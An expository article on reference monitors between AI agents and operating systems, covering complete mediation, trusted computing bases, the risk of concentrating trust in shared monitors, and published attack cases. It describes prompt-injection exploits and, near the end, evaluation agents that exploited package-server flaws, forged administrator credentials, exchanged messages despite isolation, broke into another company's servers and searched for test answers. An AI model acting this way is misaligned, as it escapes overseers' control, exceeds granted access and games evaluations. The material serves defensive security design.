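# Trust Concentration in Reference Monitors Between AI Agents and Operating Systems

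## What is a reference monitor, and why put one between an AI agent and the operating system?

A reference monitor is a component of a computer system that must approve every protected action before it happens. The idea comes from military computing in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. Operating systems still use versions of it to decide which program may read which file. Designers of AI agents now place monitors between the agent and the operating system that carries out its actions.

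An agent here is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as shell commands or file edits, and software carries them out. Familiar examples are coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which run on a developer's own machine and can read and write files, run commands and fetch web pages. Putting a monitor between such an agent and the operating system lets users run the agent without trusting the model, though they have to trust the monitor instead.

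### From model output to system action

A language model by itself changes nothing on a computer. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function with no side effects that maps a sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) to a probability distribution over the next token. The software around the model, which the paper calls the harness, makes it an agent. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools, runs whatever tool the model's output specifies, and feeds the result back so the model can choose the next step.

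Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to delete an old build folder and upload a report to a company site. To delete the folder, the model emits a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool (here the shell) and an argument (the command that removes the folder). The harness parses this text and starts a process, a running program to which the operating system attaches a user's identity. The process cannot access the disk directly, so it makes system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each call is a request to remove a file or an empty directory, and the kernel carries out these requests until the folder is gone. The upload works the same way, except that its system calls open a network connection and send the report, along with a credential (a password or access token) that the company site accepts.

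The kernel does check these requests. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter on operating-system security, describes a mechanism that authorises requests from subjects, such as users and processes, to perform operations on objects, such as files and network sockets. But an ordinary file-permission check depends on which user owns the process, and the agent's processes belong to the developer, so the agent may delete any folder that the developer may delete. Li and colleagues observe that, by default, everything the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, whether the output follows the user's request or a sentence in a downloaded file. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, describes an office assistant that has to summarise quarterly sales and email the result. It calls a database tool and then an email tool, each with credentials delegated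 from the user. An extra monitor has to distinguish what the user may do from what the agent may do on the user's behalf, because the kernel's check does not.

### Anderson's three requirements

In 1972, the Air Force mostly ran closed systems, in which every user held the same clearance and a barrier around the machine and its users kept outsiders away. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported for a panel that had to plan for a harder case, in which cleared and uncleared users shared one machine and some wrote their own programs. A malicious user in such a system is already inside the barrier and can try to subvert the operating system by programming. "Tiger teams", groups assigned to break into systems, had succeeded in every known attempt against the systems of the day.

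The panel's answer was a reference monitor that enforces the authorised relationships between subjects and objects. One can picture these as a matrix with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and in each cell the privileges (read, write, execute) that the subject has over the object. Anderson kept the name "reference monitor" for the concept and called the working hardware and software a "reference validation mechanism"; later writers commonly use the first name for both. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

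- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

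The third requirement is stricter than it looks, partly because attacks alone can never certify a monitor. A tiger team that breaks in proves that a flaw exists, but Anderson pointed out that if the team fails, the security of the system is still unknown. Somebody therefore has to be able to examine the whole monitor.

Anderson tested a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III, against the requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which amounts to a simple reference monitor. However, the program had to call GCOS III to read or write a device, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. GCOS III also failed the requirements if it was itself treated as the monitor. With its supporting software, it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too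 many to analyse completely, and successful penetration exercises had already shown that it was not tamperproof.

### Why the model counts as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, gives the AI model roughly the role of Anderson's malicious user. It makes no assumption about how a model will behave, hostile or otherwise, and argues for security that holds whether a forbidden action comes from manipulation, error or a misaligned objective.

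Manipulation is the best documented of these. A model takes in its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of tokens, so text that an attacker plants in a web page or a code file can act as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. In one of the paper's cases, a hidden prompt in a code file led Claude Code to read secret keys on the developer's machine and send them to an attacker. Errors can do damage without an attacker. A model that mistakes the new build folder for the old one will delete it using the same permissions it would use to delete the right one. Misaligned objectives are goals that the people in charge did not intend. The paper discusses an incident during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, when some of the models' safeguards were switched off. Agents pursuing their evaluation tasks broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face,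 a company that hosts AI models, without direction from an outside attacker. Whether or not "misaligned" is the right word for agents that went too far in pursuit of a test result, a monitor would have had to block the same actions.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the position paper accepts that such defences can substantially reduce the number of successful attacks. But a refusal is still output from the untrusted component, and nothing in the harness makes the agent's tool calls match its words. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points to tool-call evaluations in which a refusal in text did not reliably predict whether the agent would take the forbidden action.

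Rules written into the model's prompt ("stay in this directory") have the same weakness, as Li and colleagues show by checking them against Anderson's list. The model may ignore a rule, so an action can bypass it. Untrusted text in the same input may override the rule, so it is open to tampering. And the rule's effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can verify. Such rules are still common in shipped products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 14 policy layers in production systems and found that 5, including the instruction files of Claude Code and Cursor, rely on the model to comply. End users' rules tend to end up in these layers, while developers' rules reach software that applies them deterministically.

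*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two reasons to doubt that a robust enough model could make the monitor unnecessary. Natural-language instructions are ambiguous, so authorisation that depends on the model's reading of them is unreliable. A model's behaviour can also vary between runs, or change when an adversary changes the input. These are good reasons not to rely on the model alone, but they don't show that an outside monitor will enforce what the user meant, and the paper calls that an open problem. Part of the difficulty is the semantic gap, the difference between what an action means to the user and what the monitor can observe. For example, a command to remove a directory looks the same to the monitor whether the directory holds stale build files or the only copy of someone's work.

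### Complete mediation and the trusted computing base

Anderson's "always invoked" requirement is now usually called complete mediation, which means that no protected action can reach its target without a check. Agents make this hard because they often have several ways to do the same thing. Li and colleagues tested complete mediation on Gemini CLI, whose file tool blocks writes outside the project's workspace. The shell tool had no such check in the permission mode they tested. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the forbidden file through the shell, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had blocked the write. The file tool's check worked correctly each time, but it didn't cover writes made through the shell.

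Counting the paths from agent to system can disprove a designer's claim of complete mediation. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a kernel-level gateway for tool calls in an operating system called Anima OS. Its first version claimed 123 paths, all of them mediated, but a rebuilt test found 59, of which 43 went through a check, and the author withdrew the claim. Mediation was complete for the two groups of functions that agents normally call, but six paths through system calls remained open. Few designs come with such a candid count, and without one, a claim to mediate "every action" covers only the actions the designer thought of.

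The trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the security policy. "Trusted" means that security depends on a component, whether or not anyone has shown it to be trustworthy. For an agent, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor in the TCB. It leaves out the model and most tools, but includes any part of a tool that enforcement needs. Anderson also listed the assumptions behind the reference monitor concept: correct identification of users, physical protection of the machine, protected communications and hardware that works. A monitor between an agent and a company site depends on all of these.

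### Deciding and enforcing

A reference monitor decides whether an action is allowed, then carries it out or blocks it accordingly. Many designs give the first job to a policy engine and the second to an enforcement point. NIST, the US standards institute, adds a policy administrator, which passes the engine's decision to the enforcement point as commands. NIST calls the engine and administrator together the policy decision point.

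*AgentCap* (2026) uses one component to decide whether a tool call is allowed and another to enforce the decision. The agent proposes a call and states its purpose. The policy engine examines the agent, the request and the session so far, including where each argument came from. It can therefore permit a payment the user asked for and reject a recipient's account number that came from a document. If the engine approves the call, the agent receives a token and presents it with the call. A separate gateway verifies the token, forwards the call to the tool server and returns the result.

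*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formalizes this cycle. Let $s_k$ be the policy-relevant state of the environment before step $k$, and let $t_k$ be the tool call the agent proposes. The monitor suspends the call, works out the state that would follow, $s' = \Delta(s_k, t_k)$, and applies the policy $\Pi$ to that projected state. If $\Pi(s')$ = Block, the monitor discards the projection, the state stays at $s_k$, and the agent receives an explanation it can use to try to recover. Otherwise the tool runs and $s'$ becomes the new state. The projection is easy for the build folder, because the new state is the same disk without the folder. For the upload, the monitor needs some model of what the company site will do with the file, so the decision can be no better than that model.

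Recent designs also go beyond allow and deny. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a third outcome, review, which sends a lawful but consequential action to a human. *Kairos* (2026) can hold an effect and release it later, on the ground that a monitor limited to two outcomes will often have to either refuse legitimate work or let attacks through. If it refuses a held effect, it must notify the agent, which would otherwise carry on as though the effect had taken place.

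### Where a monitor can sit

There are four main places for the check, which differ in how far they lie from the agent's reach:

- In the agent program, the harness can pass each tool call to a checking routine before running it, as Claude Code does with its "hooks".
- At a tool gateway, a proxy between the agent and its tools inspects each request on the way through, as in AgentCap.
- In the kernel, a monitor such as *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts the system calls that a running tool makes and evaluates them before the kernel executes them.
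- On a separate machine, the security functions run on hardware of their own, an arrangement that Anderson already recommended evaluating in 1972.

A check near the model can inspect tool names and arguments but may miss the state of the resource, while a gateway can inspect the resource but may not have information about the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends checks at several layers.

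### The two chores with a monitor in place

Suppose a monitor now sits between the developer's agent and the operating system. The developer's policy permits only deletions inside the project's build directory and uploads to the company site. The monitor holds the upload credential, so the agent never sees it and cannot leak it.

The agent proposes to delete the old build folder. The enforcement point stops the call and passes it to the policy engine, which works out the folder's real location, since a link inside the build directory may point elsewhere, and finds that the policy allows the deletion. The enforcement point has the operating system remove the folder and returns the result to the agent. The agent then proposes the upload, naming a file and a destination. The policy engine checks both, and the enforcement point attaches the credential, sends the file and passes the site's reply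 back to the agent. If text on a web page had led the agent to name some other destination, the monitor would have refused the call. The monitor logs both actions and its decisions.

These duties go well beyond the yes-or-no check in Anderson's matrix, but they are ordinary for such systems. For example, *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) lists checks on a tool's output and an append-only log among the standard steps of a tool call. The agent uses what the monitor returns to learn whether the folder is gone and whether the report arrived. A developer who wants to know the next morning what the agent did will read the monitor's log.

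## How does a monitor come to hold so much trust?

The monitor that handled the build folder and the report approved both requests, but it also carried them out, kept the credential, returned the results to the agent and wrote the log. Designers usually have a good reason to give the monitor each of these jobs, because an agent that did the job itself could misuse it after a prompt injection. The job has to be outside the agent's reach, and the monitor is often the only component already there.

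### Deciding and executing

A policy engine needs facts about a request, and it cannot safely take them from the agent. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that act through outside services such as email and payment providers. The agent may propose a call, but trusted services work out who is asking, where each value came from and how risky the action is. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) adds a canonicaliser, which turns differently worded requests for the same action into one standard form. A plain-English request to deploy a payments service and two differently structured tool calls all become the same entry, so an agent cannot avoid a rule by rephrasing.

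These helpers also affect which actions are approved. If a faulty canonicaliser records a deletion in the developer's home directory as a deletion in the build directory, the policy engine will apply the rule for the build directory and approve the deletion. An attacker who controls either component can obtain the monitor's approval for an unauthorised action, meaning one that neither the user nor the policy permitted.

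A monitor that approves actions tends to take on executing them too, because time passes between approval and action. In an example from Tong and colleagues, a user approves one reimbursement email, and a compromised agent changes the recipient or the attachment just before the provider sends it. If the monitor sends the approved request itself, the agent can't make that change.

Tools create a similar problem. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a malicious tool can pass an inspection of its arguments and then start another process that does something else. The paper describes an operating-system layer for agents in which a guardian program works out which files and network addresses a tool may use, installs that list in the kernel and pauses any process that strays from it. The guardian needs high privileges to do this, so an attacker who took it over could halt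 legitimate work or install a list that permits everything.

In Fatmi's Faramesh, the monitor issues a signed permit for one specific action, and a separate executor carries out the action only if the permit matches. The monitor never handles the files or the tool's output, which Fatmi presents as a way to limit the damage when it fails. This does prevent some damage, since a monitor that never touches the report cannot alter it on the way to the company site. But the executors will run anything that carries a valid permit, so whoever controls the signing can still delete any folder the executors can reach.

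### Holding the credentials and the policy

Zou and colleagues observe that in most agent frameworks, the program that uses an identity key also stores it, so an attacker who compromises the agent gets the key too. AgentKernel instead holds each agent's private key and lets the agent request signatures without seeing the key.

Complete mediation also depends on this arrangement. An agent with its own password for the company site could upload the report without going through the monitor. Tong and colleagues therefore require every credential, network endpoint and process that could produce a protected effect to be accessible only through a checked path. A human maintainer has to keep an inventory of these, because their prototype does not discover routes that the maintainer forgot.

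Besides the upload credential, a monitor in ordinary use might hold keys to a code repository, a cloud account and a mailbox. An attacker who copied these credentials could use them from another machine, even after the monitor was repaired, until somebody revoked each one. Fatmi suggests issuing credentials only after an approval and only for the approved action. That leaves less to steal at any moment, but the monitor still controls what gets issued.

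Keeping a key in hardware has a similar limit. AgentKernel can optionally store its keys in a hardware enclave, an area of the processor that the host's software cannot read, but the agent kernel still decides what to have signed. An attacker who subverted the kernel could misuse the key without extracting it. Because Zou and colleagues use the same key to sign the record of an agent's actions, the attacker could also produce a signed record of something the agent never did.

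The policy has to be out of the agent's reach, like the rest of the monitor. Storing it centrally is also practical, because Fatmi requires all copies of a monitor that serve one organisation to use the same version. Otherwise, two copies could give different answers to the same request.

An attacker who controls the policy can misuse the monitor without breaking it. If the attacker adds the home directory to the list of places where the agent may delete files, the monitor still works as designed and logs a permitted deletion. Zou and colleagues make a similar point about honest mistakes. An overly generous policy grants access silently, and the system has no independent way to detect the error because the policy defines what is allowed. They propose a signed upper limit on each agent's permissions, which a later policy can narrow but not widen. This should help against a careless operator,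 but it offers less protection against a subverted kernel because the kernel checks the limit.

### Supplying observations and writing the log

A tool's output may contain an injected instruction, so designers route results as well as requests through the monitor. AgentKernel passes incoming text through a series of filters before the model reads it, and controls what the agent may store in memory and retrieve later. In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, the control plane, which is the software layer that governs the agents, assembles what the model sees for each stretch of reasoning. In *Kairos*, the monitor can hold back a request and meanwhile give the agent a stand-in reply so that it can keep working.

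A subverted monitor could use the same position to supply false state, which is a report about files, processes, results or approvals that does not match the real system. The agent would have trouble detecting this because complete mediation makes the monitor its only route to the disk and the network, so it has no second source to compare. The developer can at least check by opening a terminal and looking for the build folder.

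The log belongs with the monitor because no other component observes the whole sequence from proposal to outcome. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* calls for records that connect the agent's proposal, the policy decision and the reason for it, the tool call and the outcome. Without such a record, a developer who finds a folder missing may be unable to tell whether the agent requested the deletion or whether the policy allowed it.

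If the monitor is compromised, this record loses its value as evidence. Fatmi links the entries with cryptographic hashes, so that each contains a fingerprint of the one before and a later change breaks the chain. Fatmi acknowledges that this makes tampering detectable but does not prevent it, and that the trusted components still have to write correct entries. A false entry that the monitor itself writes will pass the check. The Faramesh log also records only decisions, so it can prove that the monitor approved an upload but not that the upload took place.

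### One monitor for many agents

These powers matter more when one monitor serves many agents on many machines, and organisations have reasons to share monitors this way. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* describes a central control plane that keeps identities, goals, policy and audit records for agents across a cluster of machines, partly because some rules only make sense for an organisation as a whole. For example, ten monitors that each track one agent's purchases cannot enforce a limit on total spending without sharing their figures.

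Fatmi goes further and has one control plane serve several organisations. Each organisation gets its own policies, identities and state, and no decision for one may depend on another's data. These partitions protect one customer from another's agents, but they are much less useful against a subverted control plane because the control plane maintains them.

AgentKernel also concentrates trust in a remote registry. Each machine has its own kernel, but the registry enrols developers, signs every agent's identity card and can revoke it. Revoking an agent's card also disables all the agents below it in the chain of delegation. This is useful in an emergency, but it would also let whoever controlled the registry shut down whole groups of agents. Zou and colleagues propose spreading this trust across a federation of registries, but they expect the registries to have difficulty vouching for one another.

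Sharing a monitor also makes an ordinary breakdown more disruptive. Faramesh refuses an action if the monitor crashes or cannot answer in time, and *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* also favors refusal when the policy engine or the log is unavailable. One outage can then stop every agent that depends on the service. Refusing by default is still safer, but it helps only when the monitor fails to answer. It does not protect against a subverted monitor, which can answer in time and approve the action.

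### What published designs say they trust

The five designs draw up their trusted computing bases as follows. The third column lists conditions that their authors state separately.

| Design | Stated trusted base | Other conditions | Stated consequence if a trusted part fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* | Policy engine, permission checks, mediation layer, sandbox controls, audit system, state management | Operating-system and network controls force all tool calls through mediation | Compromise of the control plane bypasses the enforcement guarantees |
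| AgentKernel, by Zou and colleagues | Identity registry, local agent kernel, adapters to the model, tools and storage, the part of the operating system's kernel that enforces tool limits, cryptography | An uncompromised host kernel; no route around the adapters | Theft of the registry's signing key allows forged agent identities |
| AID-Guard, by Tong and colleagues | Sources of user approval, request processing, the store of current permissions and its clock, the credential-holding gateway | A trusted host, a complete inventory of routes, providers that behave as declared | Varies by part, from one lost assurance to a lost core property |
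| *Kairos* | Isolation layer, monitor, host | No unmonitored channels; a model provider that does not collude with the attacker | The threat model places all three beyond the attacker's reach |
| Faramesh, by Fatmi | Canonicaliser, decision engine, decision log | Executors that obey decisions | A crash or timeout leads to refusal |

The length of a system's list of trusted software is a poor guide to the amount of trust. Faramesh has the shortest list apart from Kairos, but an executor that ignored a refusal would break the policy, so the executors belong in the trusted base under the usual definition. The host operating system also belongs there when the monitor runs on top of it. Zou and colleagues say that the agent reaches AgentKernel through only three narrow interfaces, but they do not claim that the trusted base behind those interfaces is small.

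*Kairos* assumes that the host and the monitor are "trusted and correct", which means it also assumes two of Anderson's requirements, resistance to tampering and small size. Every security argument needs some assumption of this kind, but as a result the guarantees cover only an agent that misbehaves while the monitor is sound. They don't indicate how likely the monitor is to stay sound. Faramesh also relies on correct trusted components, and its rule of refusing by default addresses breakdown rather than takeover.

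Tong and colleagues give the most detailed account of what would follow from the loss of each key or component. An attacker with the key that confirms a user's presence could fake that confirmation but could not forge the user's original approval. Stealing the key that signs permissions would not be enough either, because the server keeps its own matching record. Compromising the gateway, the permission store, the root signer or the boundary that holds the credentials would defeat the core property that depends on it. However, their threat model excludes compromised hosts and enforcement components, and their prototype assumes a trusted host. An attacker who took over that host might well gain control of several of these keys and components at once.

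In the AgentKernel paper, Zou and colleagues call the loss of the registry's signing key "catastrophic for the identity pillar", the part of the system that establishes which agent is acting. Their design principles state that compromise of one layer does not cascade to the others, but they concede in the later security analysis that a failure of identity checks can lead the input filters to trust the wrong source, and that wrong labels on stored memories can lead to overly loose limits on tools. Each layer rechecks what it receives, which should catch some of these errors. But the local kernel hosts the modules for all the layers, so rechecking would offer little protection if an attacker controlled the kernel.

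*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* lists control-plane takeover as a threat. Its enforcement principles address excessive permissions, unchecked tool calls, data leaks and outages, but none of them would stop an attacker who already controlled the policy engine.

### Expected loss and the chance of losing everything

An example with illustrative numbers shows how sharing a monitor changes risk. Ten agents each control one account worth 1 unit, and an attacker subverts each agent independently with probability 10%. The expected loss is $10 \times 0.1 = 1$ unit. To take all ten accounts, the attacker has to subvert all ten agents, which has a probability of $0.1^{10}$, or 1 in 10 billion.

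Now add one monitor for all ten agents. While it works, it stops 95% of the loss. The attacker subverts the monitor with probability 1%, and then takes everything. With $n$ agents, a probability $p$ of subverting each one, a share $s$ of the loss that a working monitor stops, and a probability $q$ of subverting the monitor, the expected loss is

$$L = (1-q)(1-s)np + qn.$$

The first term is the loss from attacks that get past a working monitor, here $0.99 \times 0.05 \times 1 = 0.0495$. The second is the loss through the monitor itself, $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$. The total is about 0.15 units, a fall of 85%, but the chance of losing all ten accounts has risen from 1 in 10 billion to at least 1%.

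On expected loss alone, the monitor is worth having until $q$ reaches

$$q^* = \frac{sp}{1-(1-s)p} = \frac{0.095}{0.995} \approx 9.5\%.$$

The number of agents cancels out of this break-even value. In practice, $q$ may change as agents are added, because a monitor that guards more accounts is worth more effort to an attacker.

Two-thirds of the remaining expected loss comes from the chance that the monitor itself is subverted. Raising the share of loss that its checks stop from 95% to 99% would reduce the total to about 0.11. Halving the chance of subversion, with the checks unchanged, would reduce it to about 0.10. Past a certain point, then, protecting the monitor reduces expected loss more than making it better at catching bad actions.

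Published tests mostly concern the checks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in agents' tasks, *Kairos* reduced the rate of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, a cut of about 94%. In a test with a fully compromised agent, Tong and colleagues blocked all 44 attacks. A value of 95% for $s$ is therefore plausible, though benchmark results may not hold elsewhere. Neither result helps estimate $q$, because the attackers in these tests went through the agent and had no access to the monitor.

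The chance of total loss depends on the agents sharing a monitor, not on monitoring itself. If each agent had its own monitor and the monitors failed independently, the expected loss would still be about 0.15, but the chance of losing all ten accounts would be under 1 in $10^{18}$. Ten copies of the same monitor software would not fail independently if one flaw compromised them all.

### When the agents share a model

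The same objection applies to the agents, which weakens the case against the shared monitor. The figure of 1 in 10 billion comes from multiplying ten 10% chances, which is correct only if one agent's failure makes the others no more likely to fail. That is unlikely when all ten agents run the same model. If a planted instruction misleads one of them, it may well mislead the others that read the same page, although random variation in the model's output could spare a few. Shared memory could also link their failures. Zou and colleagues keep each agent's memory private by default because contaminated entries could otherwise spread silently between agents.

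Even a small correlation between the agents' failures changes the comparison. Suppose each agent still has a 10% chance of being compromised, but in 1% of cases a single cause compromises all ten together. Without a monitor, the expected loss is still 1 unit, but the chance of total loss is now about 1%. Adding a monitor cuts the expected loss by 85% and leaves the chance of total loss about the same.

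In the extreme case, the agents are always compromised together, so the chance of losing everything without a monitor is 10%. If a working monitor stops 95% of these joint attacks, the chance with a monitor is about 1.5%, with 1% from a subverted monitor and roughly 0.5% from attacks that get past a sound one. In this case, the monitor reduces the chance of total loss as well as the average loss. How closely real agents resemble this case is an empirical question, and the answer will vary with what the agents read and which tools they use.

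The monitor and the agents can also fail for the same reason. If the policy engine consults a language model, text that misleads the agent might mislead the engine too, and the 95% would drop in the cases where the agent had already been misled. *Kairos* allows for this by keeping its language-model adviser out of the trusted base and using it to decide only those actions that the written policy does not settle.

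The calculation also counts each lost account as 1 unit, however it was lost. An attacker who misleads ten agents gets whatever those agents can reach, but a reliable log elsewhere may show what happened. An attacker who controls the monitor can also falsify the log, which could delay discovery of the theft and leave the stolen credentials in use for longer. The figure of 10 units may therefore be too low for a subverted monitor.

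## In what ways has a monitor been subverted or made to fail?

Some monitors failed because of bugs in their own code, and others because they kept their policy or records where the agent could change them. Attackers have also misused a component's legitimate authority or poisoned the software it was built from. Other failures came from operators' mistakes, with no attacker involved. We still can't estimate $q$, the chance that an attacker subverts the monitor, from these incidents, because there is no count of the monitors that attackers tried and failed to subvert.

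Only some of the components in these cases, such as the approval check in a coding agent, are reference monitors in the strict sense. A package server, a gateway to AI models and a Windows security product are not, but this section includes them because they had a monitor's position or privileges and failed in ways that a monitor could.

### Flaws in the code that handles requests

A monitor has to interpret whatever the agent sends, so the agent can attack it by making requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the monitor to an operating-system kernel, which must safely handle any system call from a hostile program. A bug in the code that parses requests or checks credentials may let the agent take control of the monitor.

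One well-documented failure occurred during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests in mid-2026, which ended in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had no internet access for some tasks. They could still install software through Artifactory, a third-party package manager that OpenAI hosted internally. In its technical report, OpenAI describes a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory renewed credentials. On June 26, agents with an ordinary credential exploited the flaw, and Artifactory's credential check wrongly let them obtain an administrator's. They could then run commands inside the service until it broke down on July 4.

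The code that passes results back can be flawed too. In an attack called Terminal DiLLMa, command-line tools printed a model's output without filtering out the character sequences that a terminal treats as commands, so text planted by an attacker could alter the user's clipboard or send data out. In DeepSeek's chat service, encoded program code in an uploaded text file ran in the victim's browser and let the attacker take over the victim's account. In both cases, the software treated the text as harmless output, but the program that displayed it ran the commands inside. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classes both as failures of complete mediation.

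### A supervisor in the agent's protection domain

A protection domain is the set of files, processes and other resources that a program may use. Programs that run under the same user account usually share most of these resources. If the monitor and the agent both run under the developer's account, the agent may be able to change the monitor's files or stop its process, so the monitor fails Anderson's requirement of tamper resistance even if its code has no bugs.

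Li and colleagues looked for weaknesses of this kind in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They used documentation, source code and earlier research to work out which operating-system protections the products had, then tested 25 mechanisms in 13 experiments. The results matched the analysis for 16 mechanisms and refined it for 7. The other 2, which the analysis had marked as missing, existed in a weak form.

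The products repeatedly trusted records that the agent could write. Each keeps a session transcript, which serves as a log and lets the developer resume work later. In a mode that bypasses permission checks, the agent could rewrite its own transcript in two of the three products. In tests, all three loaded a forged transcript record as a message from the user when the session resumed. Anyone who can edit a saved session can therefore insert an instruction the developer never gave. The resumed session did not inherit the earlier permission mode, which should limit the damage somewhat.

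Control over running work was also weak. Even without an attacker, a product could falsely report that it had stopped a task while the task's process kept running, because the task number referred only to a wrapper around that process. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its work, inherited their parent's permissions. In Codex CLI, a sub-agent's report could imitate the label that identifies a message's sender. Claude Code and Gemini CLI altered such text so that the imitation failed, but none of the three authenticated senders.

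The products were harder to mislead about the date. A false date in a note changed no decisions in 30 runs, apparently because the agent could check the system clock, but when a tool returned a false time, the agent accepted it in all 15 runs. In the experiments, a permission monitor built on a language model also received text that the agent controlled, which could sway its decisions.

These results cover one model, particular product versions and non-interactive runs. Li and colleagues tested whether a boundary existed and did not measure how often an attack would succeed, so their experiments identify attack routes but don't provide an estimate of $q$.

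A monitor in a separate service can still be subverted if the agent can take over code that has access to the monitor's secrets. On July 13, agents at OpenAI exploited a flaw in the part of Artifactory that processes one type of software package. According to OpenAI, code that the agents ran inside the service could read its credential-signing key, which they used to forge an administrator's credential. Keeping the key in a separate component would have put another barrier between the flaw and administrator access.

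### Policy and memory that the agent can write

An agent that can edit a monitor's policy can bypass the monitor without defeating its code. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, could edit the settings file that listed the commands it could run without asking the developer. Through prompt injection, an attacker could make the agent add commands to the list or connect to a server the attacker controlled, and then run unauthorised code on the developer's machine. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends preventing the agent from changing such files and requiring human approval for any change.

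The ChatGPT app for macOS had a memory feature that stored facts about the user for later conversations. In an attack called SpAIware, a malicious document or website planted instructions in this memory. Because the instructions stayed there after the conversation ended, the app sent the user's subsequent conversations to the attacker's server. Li and colleagues found a related weakness in coding agents, which write notes and load them as instructions in later sessions.

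*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies the ChatGPT attack as tampering with the trusted computing base because the memory was presumably a trusted source of the user's preferences. This is debatable, since the paper's list of trusted components includes the policy and the monitor but not the agent's memory. The classification makes sense if the system treats the agent's memories as permission to act. If a separate policy decides what the agent may do, false memories can mislead the agent but cannot widen its permissions.

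### Eleven attacks, sorted by principle

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven published attacks on agents and lists the security principles that each one violated. It lists tampering with the trusted computing base in two, the attacks on Amp and on ChatGPT's memory, and incomplete mediation in three: Terminal DiLLMa, the DeepSeek attack and an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. In the Copilot attack, a hidden prompt in a message led the assistant to search the user's private data without verifying each step with the user.

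The table lists failures of other principles more often. All eleven attacks are marked as violating secure information flow, which should keep sensitive data from reaching untrusted places, and six as violating least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. Most of the attacks therefore worked without altering a trusted component, because the agent already had enough access to do the damage.

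The counts depend on some judgement. The paper describes an attack on Cursor, an AI code editor, as involving both tampering with the trusted base and incomplete mediation, but the table marks neither. Counting both would raise the counts to three and four.

These counts also come from selected cases, so they can't be used as a failure rate. Nobody knows how many attacks of each kind failed or went unreported, and ten of the eleven cases come from one security researcher's blog. All eleven begin with content that the agent reads, such as a web page or a document, so an attack through a poisoned software update could not have appeared in the set, however common such attacks were.

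### The confused deputy

A monitor whose code and policy are intact can still do harm if somebody gets it to use its authority for the wrong purpose. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account. It tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare's users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in its own directory, where ordinary users could not write. To let it store them, the operators gave the compiler permission to write anywhere in that directory.

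The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system correctly determined that the compiler had permission to write there and allowed the request, so the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user did not have permission to change the file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

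Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who installed it. It had no way to specify which authority to use for a particular file. The code that wrote debugging output was correct until the operators gave the compiler the extra permission. Adding rules didn't help much, because each new rule tended to open a security hole or break a legitimate program. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen logical "ands" and "ors".

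His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and gives its holder permission to use it. The operators would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply one for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

The same mistake is easy to make in a monitor for AI agents. Suppose the developer's monitor keeps its log in a protected folder and also saves reports for the agent. If the agent asks it to save a report under the log file's name, and the monitor relies on its own permission to write there, it will overwrite its log. Prompt injection can make the agent a confused deputy too. The agent then uses the developer's authority on behalf of a web page, and the monitor uses its own authority on behalf of the agent. To prevent this, the monitor has to check whose authority each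 request relies on, as well as whether it can carry out the request.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

At OpenAI in 2026, Artifactory became a confused deputy on a larger scale. It had internet access so that it could download software packages for agents without access, but the agents found that they could also make it send requests to other internet addresses. Like the compiler, Artifactory used its own authority for someone who lacked it, though in Artifactory's case software flaws made this possible.

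OpenAI dates the agents' first unintended internet access through the service to May 26. By then they were also using Artifactory to exchange messages, although many of them were supposed to work in isolation. At first they didn't need a software flaw to do this, because the shared credentials OpenAI had given them to fetch packages also let them leave files for one another.

After the outage in early July, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weak points and rebuilt it. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. By the next day, agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Some then searched Hugging Face's systems for answers to their test questions. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of the company's production server workers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

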